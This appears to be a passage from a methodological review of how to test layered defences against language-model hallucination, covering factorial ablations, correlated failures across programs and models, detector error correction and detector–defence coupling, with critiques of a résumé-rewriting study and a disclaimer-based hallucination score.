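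Liu also reports that a model with one fixed effect per component and no interactions explains 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores. Tool use alone accounts for about 86% of the variation, as one can calculate from the same scores, so the 91.6% is little evidence of how the other four components combine, and weak support for testing fewer combinations. Part of the tool-use effect also comes from the set-up, because the instructions for that component included the command for submitting an answer. Experimenters should check that switching a component on or off changes only that component.

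The main benefit of a full factorial is that it can reveal a combination that beats the full stack. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the full system got 24% right, while tool use, structured reasoning and reflection together got 43%. In the published scores, adding reflection to tool use raised accuracy from 22% to 33%. This contradicts Liu's argument that a developer who started from tool use and added one component at a time would have stopped at tool use because no single addition helps.

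A component's effect can also depend on the model. Adding reflection to tool use on HotpotQA lowered the 8B model's score by an average of 0.040 over ten seeds. It raised the score of the 70B version of the same model by 0.072, but that result comes from a single run.

If 32 cells are too many, half of them may be enough. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four additions to a coding agent that writes input files for a geophysics simulator: document retrieval, a memory sheet, a validator the agent could call, and a compulsory check before it finished. They ran eight of the 16 possible combinations, those with an even number of additions switched on. The mean quality score was 0.880 for the four combinations with retrieval and 0.917 for the four without it, so retrieval seems to have made the files worse.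 The other three additions each changed the mean score by about 0.01 or less.

Testing only half the cells can make some interactions impossible to tell apart. With four layers, if the half contains only cells with an even number of layers switched on, retrieval and the compulsory check are in the same state exactly when the validator and the memory sheet are, so an interaction between the first pair looks identical to one between the second. With five layers, a well-chosen half of 16 cells avoids this problem as long as three-way interactions are negligible. In a quarter, which has eight cells, even the effects of single layers can't be separated from interactions.

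### The résumé ablation

Indukuri and Agrawal used the cumulative design, starting with the prompt rules (L4). Their tests ran on GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 0.

| Layers on | Incidents in 25 résumés | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | n/a |
| L4, prompt rules | 0 | −62 |
| L4 and L1, release dates | 3 | +3 |
| L4, L1 and L2, cloud filter | 2 | −1 |
| L4, L1, L2 and L3, bullet count | 4 | +2 |
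| All five, with L5, reviewing model | 3 | −1 |

If the counts are taken at face value, the prompt rules produced the entire reduction, and the release-date layer then introduced three errors. Two of these were anachronisms, which that layer is meant to prevent. Naming recent technologies in the prompt may have made the model more likely to mention them, but differences of one to three incidents in 25 résumés are too small to support any explanation, especially since some incidents may be false alarms over job titles.

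The order of the layers also affects how much credit each one gets. If the cloud filter had come first, it would have been credited with removing most or all of the 55 foreign cloud terms, and the prompt rules would have had little left to remove.

In the prompt-only cell, foreign cloud terms fell from 55 to zero even though the cloud filter was off. The filter would have had nothing to remove, so this cell gives no estimate of what it adds when the prompt rules fail. Zero incidents in 25 résumés does not mean the true rate is zero, but it leaves very little room for four more layers to show an improvement.

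It is also unclear why the rules worked so well. Indukuri and Agrawal give examples in four categories: keep every bullet point, leave education details alone, do not invent companies, and keep metrics realistic for the period. None of the examples mentions cloud services. The complete prompt may contain a rule that does, or the rules may have made the model more cautious, so that it rewrote less. Comparing those 25 outputs with the originals would help to distinguish these explanations, as would switching the categories on one at a time.

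The study ran 16 of the 72 possible combinations of six configurations, three models and four temperatures. Testing every subset of the five layers would have taken 384 combinations. That full set isn't necessary, but the 16 omit tests needed to support the paper's main conclusion. Indukuri and Agrawal write that the prompt-only result does not generalise to other models and temperatures, and that the rule-based layers are most valuable there, but they never ran the prompt rules alone on another model or at another temperature.

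Their best evidence is that anachronisms under the full defence rose from one at temperature 0 to four at temperature 1.0. The layer against anachronisms works through the prompt, so the rise suggests that the model follows its instructions less reliably at higher temperatures. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the other layers are needed, because the four anachronisms got past all of them. It also doesn't show how the prompt rules would have done alone at higher temperatures. At temperature 0, they did slightly better alone than in the full stack.

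The evidence about weaker models is thinner. Indukuri and Agrawal cite the undefended error rates, which were 2.48 incidents per résumé for GPT-4.1-nano and 5.36 for GPT-4o-mini. But the undefended systems had no prompt rules, so these rates measure how often each model errs without instructions, not how well it follows them. With the full defence on, all three models produced exactly one anachronism.

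Testing the prompt rules alone in three more cells would mostly settle the matter: GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 1.0, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0. The undefended and full-stack results for these settings already exist. At the study's average of about 42 model calls per condition, the three cells would take roughly 130 calls. If they also came out near zero, the study would contain no evidence that the other four layers are worth having on these inputs. If foreign cloud terms appeared, a fourth cell with the rules and the filter would show what the filter adds, as long as the detector did not share the filter's code.

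An experimenter starting afresh could vary all five layers, two models and two temperatures in one 16-cell fractional design. This would estimate the average effect of each factor without mixing it with pairwise interactions. But the claim about generalisation concerns interactions between the prompt rules and the model or the temperature, and this design would mix those with other interactions. The three extra cells take less work and test the claim directly.

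Any new run should also record the parts of the system that have no layer number, such as the rule that leaves older roles unchanged. Indukuri and Agrawal do not say in which configurations this rule was on. If it was off in the baseline and on everywhere else, some of the fall from 62 to 0 is due to this rule.

### Why the miss rates of layers do not simply multiply

Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates can replace a combined test only if the layers fail independently, so that an error that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Two independent layers that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4%, and a third like them would bring the total down to 0.8%. But if all the layers miss the same errors, the total stays at 20%, however many the developer adds.

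Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote on the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

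Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures were independent. Multiplying failure rates can badly underestimate how often two programs fail together. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on 936. Multiplying their failure rates predicts 0.3 joint failures in a million inputs, but there were 323, so version 20 failed on every input that version 8 did.

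The programmers had made similar mistakes. Several overlooked the same special case in the geometry, and others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers at limited precision. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one small problem they had tested and did not claim that N-version programming is useless. Its supporters criticised the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of making inaccurate statements about it.

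A recent repeat supports the original finding. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents the same specification and obtained 48 acceptable programs, using 23 models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. Most of the faulty programs had computed the wrong kind of circle around three points.

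Even so, when Ron and colleagues took majority votes among three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. More than half of the single-program failures came from one bad program, which the other two could outvote. The shared mistake was harder to remove, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs. Extra layers are similarly good at covering for one weak layer but poor at covering for a mistake they all make.

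In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found that, across 224 programming problems, votes among five AI-written programs achieved 44% of the improvement they would have if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, they achieved less than 30%. Using different models helps, but they can also make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Better models may not solve this either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

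Layers can miss the same errors without sharing a flaw, because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose two layers catch all of the easier half of errors, and each independently misses 40% of the harder half. Each layer then misses 20% of all errors. Both miss 16% of the harder half, which is 8% of all errors and twice the 4% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

Counting the errors that both layers miss shows how far the layers depart from independence. If there are *T* errors and the layers miss *F*₁ and *F*₂ of them, the expected number missed by both under independence is *F*₁*F*₂/*T*. Nogueira and colleagues use this formula for programs and test cases, but it works equally well for two filters run over the same saved text. It doesn't work for prompt rules, because the errors they prevent never appear in the text. For those, the experimenter needs the four cells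 of the interaction formula and can compare e(A and B) with e(A) × e(B)/e(none). In the résumé study this comparison is impossible at temperature 0 on GPT-4.1-nano, because the prompt-only count is zero and so the product is zero whatever the filter does.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the right answer if the experimenter measures the second layer's rate on the errors that got past the first. This matters most when the second layer is a reviewing model. *VeriSim* (2026), which simulates patients to test medical AI, cut hallucinations to 6.7% with a verifier built on the same base model as the generator, but acknowledges that the model may partly be agreeing with itself.

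Indukuri and Agrawal argue that their reviewer avoids the writing model's biases because it is a separate instance. The results on same-model programs give little reason to expect a second copy of the same model to avoid those biases. The reviewer also checks how well the rewrite matches the job advertisement, so an advertisement that leads the writing model to invent experience gives the reviewer a reason to accept the invented experience.

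## How detector errors distort a measured reduction

The calculations so far assume that the detector makes no errors, but real detectors miss some hallucinations and flag some correct outputs. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinations that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of correct outputs that it leaves unflagged. An experimenter who knows both can work out how far the detector's errors distort a measured reduction.

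### Missed errors and false alarms

Suppose a share *p* of outputs contains a hallucination. The detector flags some of these correctly and some of the others by mistake, so the rate it measures is

measured rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

If a defence cuts the true error rate from 10% to 1%, a reduction of 90%, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 would measure a reduction of about 72%. In 1,000 undefended outputs, the detector would flag 80 of the 100 errors and 18 of the 900 correct outputs, giving a measured rate of 9.8%. In 1,000 defended outputs, it would flag 8 of the 10 errors and about 20 of the 990 correct outputs, giving a measured rate of about 2.8%.

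The whole distortion comes from the false alarms. Without them, the detector would measure error rates of 8% in the baseline outputs and 0.8% in the defended ones, a reduction of exactly 90%, even though it missed a fifth of the errors. Missed errors don't change the percentage reduction if the detector misses the same share of them in both sets of outputs. They still lower the measured residual rate, which would be 0.8% when the true rate is 1%.

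A good defence produces more correct outputs, and the detector wrongly flags some of them as errors. Even if a defence removed every error, this detector would still flag 2% of the outputs, so the measured reduction could not exceed about 80%. The table repeats the example with other specificities.

| Specificity | Measured baseline | Measured with defence | Measured reduction | Largest possible reduction |
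|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 8.0% | 0.8% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.98 | 9.8% | 2.8% | 72% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 12.5% | 5.8% | 54% | 60% |
| 0.90 | 17.0% | 10.7% | 37% | 41% |

A detector's alarms also become less reliable as the defence improves. In the example, the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, falls from 82% (80 of 98) in the baseline to 29% (8 of 28) in the defended arm. Developers who review a defended system's remaining alarms should expect many to be false, and they can't apply a precision figure from the baseline to the defended outputs.

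### How accurate detectors are

Many researchers have counted an answer as a hallucination if it has a low ROUGE score, which measures how many words the answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this method with the judgement of three people on 200 answers from a small Mistral model. ROUGE flagged 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong, but only 40.1% of the answers it flagged were wrong. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, caught the same share of wrong answers, and 73.6% of the answers it flagged were wrong.

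The 40.1% probably makes ROUGE look worse than it usually is, because the sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed. Across three full datasets, ROUGE's precision on the same model averaged 62.9% when measured against the judge's labels, so on average about 37% of the answers it flagged were still false alarms.

Other detectors look for signs of hallucination in the model's internal activations. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested several of these on RAGTruth, a dataset that combines question answering, summarisation and turning structured data into text. They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated output above a random correct one, so random guessing scores 0.5. A leading detector, ReDeEP, scored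 0.73 to 0.75 on outputs from Llama-2 7B. A rule that flagged every data-to-text output and nothing else scored 0.71, because 86% of those outputs contained hallucinations, compared with about half for the other two tasks.

When Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on another dataset, SQuAD, overall scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.55. The same problem could affect tests of defences, because defended outputs may also be unlike the detector's training data. A detector that had learned only to recognise the task would show no reduction, however good the defence was, because the task is the same with and without the defence.

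Comparisons under a single protocol haven't found a detector that works for every task and model. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that the detectors' accuracy depended on both the task and the model that wrote the text. Access to a model's internals raised the best achievable score but did not reliably improve results. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, so the scores measure agreement with that model, not necessarily with the truth.

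*Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) reports that the ranking of four detectors nearly reversed between two small models. But those models answered only 12 and 5 of 200 questions correctly, so the reversal may be due to chance. On a second dataset, an automatic labeller marked about 60% of the answers as correct, although published accuracy figures for models of that size are below 30%. Judged against those labels, all four detectors looked close to useless. Comparing the model accuracy implied by the labels with published figures is a quick way to catch this problem.

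Model judges do well compared with other hallucination detectors. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025), which covered text from 37 models, found that detection metrics often failed to match human judgments and that using GPT-4 as a judge gave the best results overall. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found a basic model judge competitive with specialised detectors on tasks with retrieved documents, though all of them had ample room for improvement.

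Even so, a judge can perform poorly on a particular task. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured two judges by Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. *J* is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to errors. The detector in the worked example has a *J* of 0.78. Fiedler's judges scored between 0.40 and 0.67 on mathematics answers and between 0.09 and 0.53 on biology answers.

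### When the defence changes the detector's accuracy

If a detector is equally accurate in both arms, its errors can only make a defence look less effective than it is. This no longer holds if the defence changes how the outputs read.

Suppose a defence removes no errors but makes the wording vaguer, so that the detector's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.40. The true error rate stays at 10%, but the measured rate falls from 9.8% to 5.8%. Now suppose another defence cuts the true error rate from 10% to 1% but adds caveats that the detector often mistakes for errors, so that its specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.95. The measured rate again falls from 9.8% to 5.8%, the same 41% reduction as for the defence that removed no errors.

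Answer length can distort a measured reduction. *The Illusion of Progress* found that answers of more than 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) consistently fell below the usual ROUGE threshold, whether or not they were right. Telling a model to be brief would therefore reduce the number of "hallucinations" that ROUGE flags, even if the short answers were wrong as often as the long ones.

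*The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination, while OpenHalDet excludes refusals, so a defence that makes a model decline more often would look worse under the first rule than under the second. Temperature can also change the accuracy of detectors that compare repeated answers, and a detector that shares code with the defence tends to miss whatever the defence missed.

### Correcting the measured rates

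Rearranging the formula for the measured rate gives an estimate of the true one:

estimated true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the worked example, the correction turns 9.8% back into 10% and 2.8% back into 1%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. Its formulas estimate the share of correct answers, so it swaps the meanings of sensitivity and specificity.

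The correction needs a yes-or-no verdict on each unit, whether a response, a claim or a job on a résumé. It also needs a detector that is better than chance, and sensitivity and specificity figures that hold for the outputs under test. Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. If so, an experimenter can label one set of outputs and apply the sensitivity and specificity measured on it to other sets, even if errors are more or less common there.

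Fiedler shows what can happen when that assumption fails. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with one shared set of labels put Gemma 33 points behind, further from the truth than the raw verdicts. Using separate labels for each model gave an estimate of −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −63.5 to +52.8. The same could happen when comparing two arms of a defence test, because the defence may change how easy the outputs are to grade.

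When error rates are low, small mistakes in the estimated specificity can change the corrected reduction substantially, even if the detector is equally accurate in both arms. In the worked example, estimating the specificity as 0.975 instead of 0.98 would give a corrected reduction of 96%, while estimating it as 0.985 would give 85%. Measuring specificity to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 hand-labelled correct outputs.

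### Human labels from both arms

The safest source for these figures is a random sample from each arm, labelled by people who don't know which arm each output came from. However, a plain random sample may contain too few errors to estimate sensitivity. For example, 200 defended outputs with a 1% error rate would contain only about two errors.

A better plan is to read every flagged output and a random sample of the unflagged ones. With 1,000 outputs per arm, the detector in the example flags only 126 in total. The true rate in each arm is the share of outputs flagged times the share of flagged outputs that contain an error, plus the share unflagged times the share of unflagged outputs that contain an error. The flagged and unflagged shares have to come from the whole arm, because the labelled sample over-represents flagged outputs.

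The number of missed errors is still hard to estimate, because the defended arm has only 2 among its 972 unflagged outputs and a sample of 200 would probably contain neither.

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine human labels with a detector's verdicts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it for scientific data in general in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies it to evaluation. In its simplest form, it takes the detector's rate on the unlabelled outputs and adds the human error rate minus the detector's rate in the labelled sample. Suppose the detector flags 2.8% of the unlabelled defended outputs. In a random labelled sample of 300, it flags 9 (3.0%) and people find 4 errors (1.3%). The estimated error rate is 2.8 + 1.3 − 3.0, or about 1.1%.

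This estimate is unbiased even if the detector is biased, provided the labelled outputs are a random sample from the same arm. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if errors are more common in the labelled set than in the test set, so labels from the baseline can't be used for the defended outputs.

A poor detector can make the simple version less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the detector between zero and one according to how well it predicts the human labels. Fiedler's formula for the best weight gives the detector in the worked example about 0.79 in the baseline arm and 0.29 in the defended arm. In Fiedler's biology test, this method identified the better model but estimated the gap at about 15 points instead of 4.8.

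When few errors remain, the detector may not be worth using to estimate the error rate. Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting a judge's estimate with human labels is more precise than estimating the rate directly from the same number of labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 93% for a true error rate of 10%, and just over 99% for a rate of 1%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

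All of these methods treat the human labels as correct, so reports should explain how people produced those labels. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues, 2025) found that published human evaluations of hallucination often leave out the guidelines, the agreement between annotators, or who the annotators were. The guidelines also need to specify the unit to be labelled. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, the same detector prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the metric and on whether the labels mark characters, words, entities or sentences.

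### The changed job titles in the résumé study

Indukuri and Agrawal made an informal correction for false alarms. In their ablation, three incidents remained under the full defence and none under the prompt rules alone. They judged that two of the three, both changed job titles, were probably false alarms. Excluding those two lowers the rate from 0.12 to 0.04 per résumé, and they conclude that the gap between the two configurations most likely comes from the detector. Their tables still include all three incidents, so readers can judge for themselves.

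The two incidents may not be false alarms. In the paper's example, "Senior Data Analyst" became "Lead Data Analyst". The candidate never held the second title and nothing in the résumé supports it, so an employer who checked might well object.

The exclusion also applied to only one arm. The undefended system had no title or company incidents in that cell, so this second look could only make the defence look better. Elsewhere, Indukuri and Agrawal left in eight such incidents for the GPT-4o-mini baseline and four for the Llama baseline. Removing every title and company incident from both arms would have raised the reduction from 95.2% to 98.4% for GPT-4.1-nano and from 97.3% to 99.1% for Llama, and lowered it from 99.3% to 99.2% for GPT-4o-mini.

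Across the four temperatures, GPT-4.1-nano had three of these incidents without the defence and nine with it. If they are false alarms, the detector was less accurate on the defended outputs, and if they are real, the defended system changed more titles. The counts are small and all come from the same 25 résumés, but either explanation would matter more than the two exclusions.

A fair exclusion needs a rule written before anyone sees the results. For example, a changed job title could count as an error if it alters the person's seniority or type of work, but not if it only expands an abbreviation. Someone who already knows that the full defence did worse than the prompt rules has a reason to excuse its errors, even if they mean well.

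A reader who doesn't know the configuration should then apply the rule to the flagged incidents from every arm. This might take an hour, since the published counts contain only 30 title and company incidents across all 16 conditions. The reader should see only the original and rewritten titles and company names, because foreign cloud terms elsewhere in the résumé could reveal which version is undefended.

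The reader should also check some unflagged roles in full, because reviewing only the flagged ones can remove false alarms from the count but can't add fabrications the detector missed. Indukuri and Agrawal define fabrication to include inflated figures and invented certifications, but their detector checks only titles and company names.

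## Detectors that share logic with the defence

The cloud filter in the résumé study and the detector used to evaluate it call the same function. If that function fails to recognise an invented skill, the filter lets it through and the detector doesn't count it, so the experimenter records zero errors for a résumé that still contains one. This is detector–defence coupling, where the detector and the defence tend to catch or miss the same errors. It can make a weak defence look perfect, and under simple assumptions one can calculate how much it exaggerates the defence's effect.

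### How coupling inflates a reduction

Suppose a defence removes exactly the errors it catches and adds no new ones, and the detector never raises a false alarm. Let *A* be the event that the defence catches a given error, and *D* the event that the detector would catch it. The true reduction is then *P*(*A*), the share of all errors that the defence catches.

The detector sees only some of the errors. Without the defence, it counts a share *P*(*D*) of them. With the defence on, it counts only those that it can catch and the defence missed. Therefore

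measured reduction = 1 − *P*(*D* and not *A*) / *P*(*D*) = *P*(*A* | *D*)

The measured reduction is the share of *detectable* errors that the defence catches. It equals the true reduction if the defence and the detector are independent, meaning the defence is just as likely to catch an error whether or not the detector would. If both run the same function, the defence catches every detectable error, so the measured reduction is 100% even if the defence misses most errors.

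In the table below, an undefended system makes 100 errors, the defence catches 60 of them, and the detector can also catch 60. The true reduction is 60% in every row.

| Relation between detector and defence | Detected without the defence | Detected with it | Measured reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60 | 24 | 60% |
| Mostly catch the same errors | 60 | 6 | 90% |
| Same function | 60 | 0 | 100% |

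In each case, 40 errors reach the user and the detector's sensitivity on undefended outputs is 60%. Checking the detector against human labels on those outputs would therefore not reveal the coupling. The difference appears only among the 40 remaining errors, of which the detector finds 24, 6 or none.

Sensitivity on undefended outputs bounds the true reduction, however strongly the detector and defence are coupled. If the detector's sensitivity is *s* and the measured reduction is *m*, the detectable errors that the defence has caught make up a share *ms* of all errors. The detector misses a share 1 − *s*, and the defence may have caught anything from none to all of those. The true reduction therefore lies between *ms* and *ms* + 1 − *s*. With a sensitivity of 60% and a measured reduction of 90%, the true reduction could be anywhere from 54% to 94%.

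If the detector and the filter are the same function, the true reduction is at the bottom of that range and equals the function's sensitivity. An experimenter can then estimate the reduction without running the defended system, by hand-labelling undefended outputs and measuring the share of errors the function flags.

When a filter uses the detector's own function, it also removes every passage that the detector would have wrongly flagged. These false alarms would otherwise limit the measured reduction. Instead, they count as errors prevented, even though the filter has removed good text.

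Coupling can also make a defence look worse than it is. If a team builds its detector from user complaints about errors that got past the filter, the detector might detect all 40 errors that the filter misses but only 20 of the 60 that the filter blocks. The detected count would then fall from 60 to 40, a measured reduction of 33%, when the true reduction is 60%.

### Degrees of coupling

A detector and a defence can share much less than a function.

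| What they share | Effect on the measured reduction |
|---|---|
| The same code | 100% by construction |
| The same rule, programmed twice | 100% unless the two programs differ by mistake |
| The same reference list | Neither covers what the list omits, but the defence can still fail on listed items |
| The same model or model family | Both tend to accept the same plausible errors |
| A score that also served as a training target | The score can improve more than the outputs do |
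| A score that counts something the defence adds | The score can improve even if every error remains |

The coupling between detector and defence is generally strongest when they share code and weakest when they share only a model family. The two kinds of shared score are harder to rank. If developers train a model to score well with a particular judge and then report that judge's verdicts, the inflation depends on how strongly the training optimised for the judge and how easily the judge can be fooled. A system that keeps rewriting an answer until its score passes a threshold has a similar problem without any training. A score that counts something the defence adds may be inflated even if the scorer makes no mistakes, because it doesn't count errors.

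The framework in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* recommends checking each corrected output with the same metrics that triggered the correction, and sending any remaining errors to another detector or a person. This is sensible in daily operation because it catches failed repairs. But it is weak evidence of how many hallucinations remain, because an error that the metrics miss never triggers a correction and also passes the second check.

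### Recounting the résumé study

Indukuri and Agrawal disclose the shared cloud function. They mark every affected figure in their tables, describe the zero counts as true by construction, and say they can't tell whether the filter removes foreign cloud terms or only hides them from their detector.

The function's rules would let three kinds of invention pass both the filter and the detector. If the only AWS term a rewrite adds is SageMaker, a machine-learning service, the function reports nothing, because it needs two services or an explicit keyword such as "aws". If the original role already mentions AWS, the model can add any number of AWS services that the candidate never used, because no new vendor appears. The list also omits platforms such as Salesforce and SAP, as Indukuri and Agrawal acknowledge.

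They describe the other three detectors as distinct from the defences, but H3, which looks for lost bullet points, uses the same rule as the L3 layer. L3 accepts a rewritten role if it has lost at most one bullet point, and H3 flags a role if it has lost more than one. If the model's rewrites keep failing this rule, L3 copies the missing bullet points back from the original, so H3 has nothing to find when L3 is on. This overlap doesn't affect the published reductions, because H3 found no incidents in any undefended batch. Its only incident in the study came from a configuration without L3.

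The case of H1, the anachronism detector, is less clear. The paper describes L1 as adding release dates to the prompt from a curated mapping, and H1 as checking the output against a curated mapping of release years. It does not specify whether these are the same table, but the released code should show this. If they are, the prompt includes release dates for the same technologies that H1 checks. A model could then avoid LangChain in a 2019 role and still add another recent tool that is missing from the table.

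If the layer and the detector shared a table, they would also make the same mistakes. The published extract dates retrieval-augmented generation (having a model look up documents before it answers) to 2022, although according to the paper, researchers introduced it in 2020. The layer and the detector would both treat it as an anachronism in a 2021 role, while a detector with a different table might not.

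Even so, this coupling is much weaker than that of the cloud filter, and H1 did find anachronisms with L1 on.

H4, which checks job titles and companies, shares the least logic with a defence. When L3 stops retrying, it matches rewritten roles to the originals by title and company, and restores the original role if it finds no match. That should undo changed titles, but H4 still found some under the full defence, so the rule doesn't remove them all.

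The cloud counts therefore need to be excluded. The table compares the published reductions with those from the other three detectors. Each pair of numbers gives incidents without and with the full defence.

| Model and temperature | All detectors | Reduction | Without cloud terms | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, 0 | 62 → 3 | 95.2% | 7 → 3 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, 0.3 | 53 → 4 | 92.5% | 8 → 4 | 50% |
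| GPT-4.1-nano, 0.7 | 43 → 4 | 90.7% | 9 → 4 | 56% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, 1.0 | 45 → 6 | 86.7% | 9 → 6 | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 0 | 134 → 1 | 99.3% | 28 → 1 | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0 | 111 → 3 | 97.3% | 23 → 3 | 87% |

The range of reductions drops from 86.7–99.3% to about 33–96%. The defence still looks strong on GPT-4o-mini and Llama, which made more than 20 other errors each. The percentages for GPT-4.1-nano are based on too few incidents to mean much. At temperature 1.0, one fewer incident under the defence would have raised the reduction from 33% to 44%.

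These lower figures shouldn't replace the published ones as estimates of the defence's overall effect, because they leave out the most common error. If the filter does remove nearly all foreign cloud terms, the published figures are closer to the truth.

The ablation provides some better evidence, because in its two defended configurations without the cloud filter, H2 shared no code with any active layer and still found no foreign cloud terms. The shared function therefore can't explain the fall from 55 to 0, although H2 would still have missed SageMaker appearing on its own. The 57% figure is therefore probably too low for GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 0.

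But the filter was on in every defended run with another model or temperature, so those zeros don't show how many foreign terms remained. This matters most for GPT-4o-mini and Llama, which had 106 and 88 foreign cloud terms without the defence.

### A score that rewards disclaimers

The detectors in the résumé study at least count errors. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) uses a score that mostly counts signs of caution. Three agents work on each answer in turn, and a fourth scores it at each stage. The first agent is instructed to answer with full confidence and avoid all disclaimers. The second looks for unsupported claims and replaces them with cautious wording, and the third edits the result into a final answer.

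Gosmar and Dahl ran 310 prompts, of which 217 asked about uncertain topics and 93 pressed the system to elaborate on invented facts. Their score takes the density of unverified claims and subtracts four things they regard as good: references to evidence, labels such as "fictional", framing of the content as unreal or uncertain, and visible reasoning or annotations. A more negative score is supposed to mean fewer hallucinations. With equal weights, the score went from −0.0303 for the first agent to −0.0404 for the third, which they report as a 33% improvement. Other weightings gave improvements of 31% to 36%.

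The next table breaks that change down by component. The last column shows how much each component changed the sum before scaling, and a negative number counts as an improvement.

| Component | First agent | Third agent | Effect on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified claims | 0.477 | 0.488 | +0.011 |
| References to evidence | 0.303 | 0.273 | +0.030 |
| Labels such as "fictional" | 0.135 | 0.184 | −0.049 |
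| Framing as unreal or uncertain | 0.348 | 0.551 | −0.203 |
| Visible reasoning and annotations | 0.146 | 0.086 | +0.060 |
| Total | | | −0.151 |

The density of unverified claims, the component closest to what most people mean by hallucination, rose slightly. The whole improvement comes from labels and framing, the kind of wording that the first agent was told to avoid and the second was told to add. The comparison therefore shows mainly that the agents followed their instructions. Gosmar and Dahl report the rise in unverified claims and say it could be a real trade-off or a product of using a model to do the scoring.

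The measure of visible reasoning and annotations overlaps with the defence even more literally. It searches for words including "whisper" and "confidence", which are also the names of fields in the second agent's output format. This component rose from 0.146 to 0.395 at the second stage, then fell to 0.086 when the third agent removed the annotations.

The same problem is easier to see in an earlier paper, *Hallucination Mitigation Using Agentic AI Natural Language-Based Frameworks* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2025), because it prints the agents' instructions. Gosmar and Dahl asked about 310 imaginary subjects, such as the lost Library of Avencord. They instructed the first agent not to include explicit disclaimers and both reviewers to include them, "even if it is a repetition", then used a score that rewarded disclaimers.

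From the first agent to the last, the two measures of disclaimers and framing rose by 0.75 and 0.83. The density of factual claims fell by only 0.015, and references to supposed evidence, which the score counts as a fault, rose by 0.020. Without the disclaimers and framing, the score would have worsened very slightly.

In a revised version, Gosmar and Dahl acknowledge that the score measures how an answer frames its content, and that its improvement does not represent a proportional fall in hallucinated content. They also withdrew the original percentage reductions, which reached more than 2,700%, because the starting score was close to zero.

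The revision also reverses the sign of one component. The original score subtracted references to evidence, as the 2026 score still does, but Gosmar and Dahl now argue that citing apparent evidence for something that doesn't exist makes an answer worse. With the corrected sign, the improvement in the 2026 results would be about 140% instead of 33% for the same answers. The correction suits the prompts with invented claims better than the other 217, where the evidence cited may be real.

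Disclaimers have value. A reader who is told that the Library of Avencord is a legend is better off than one who gets a confident description of its towers. But "legend" is still wrong, because the researchers made the library up, and the final answer still describes scholars whose discoveries there "shifted the course of history". It would be accurate to say that the system's answers more often signal that their content is speculative.

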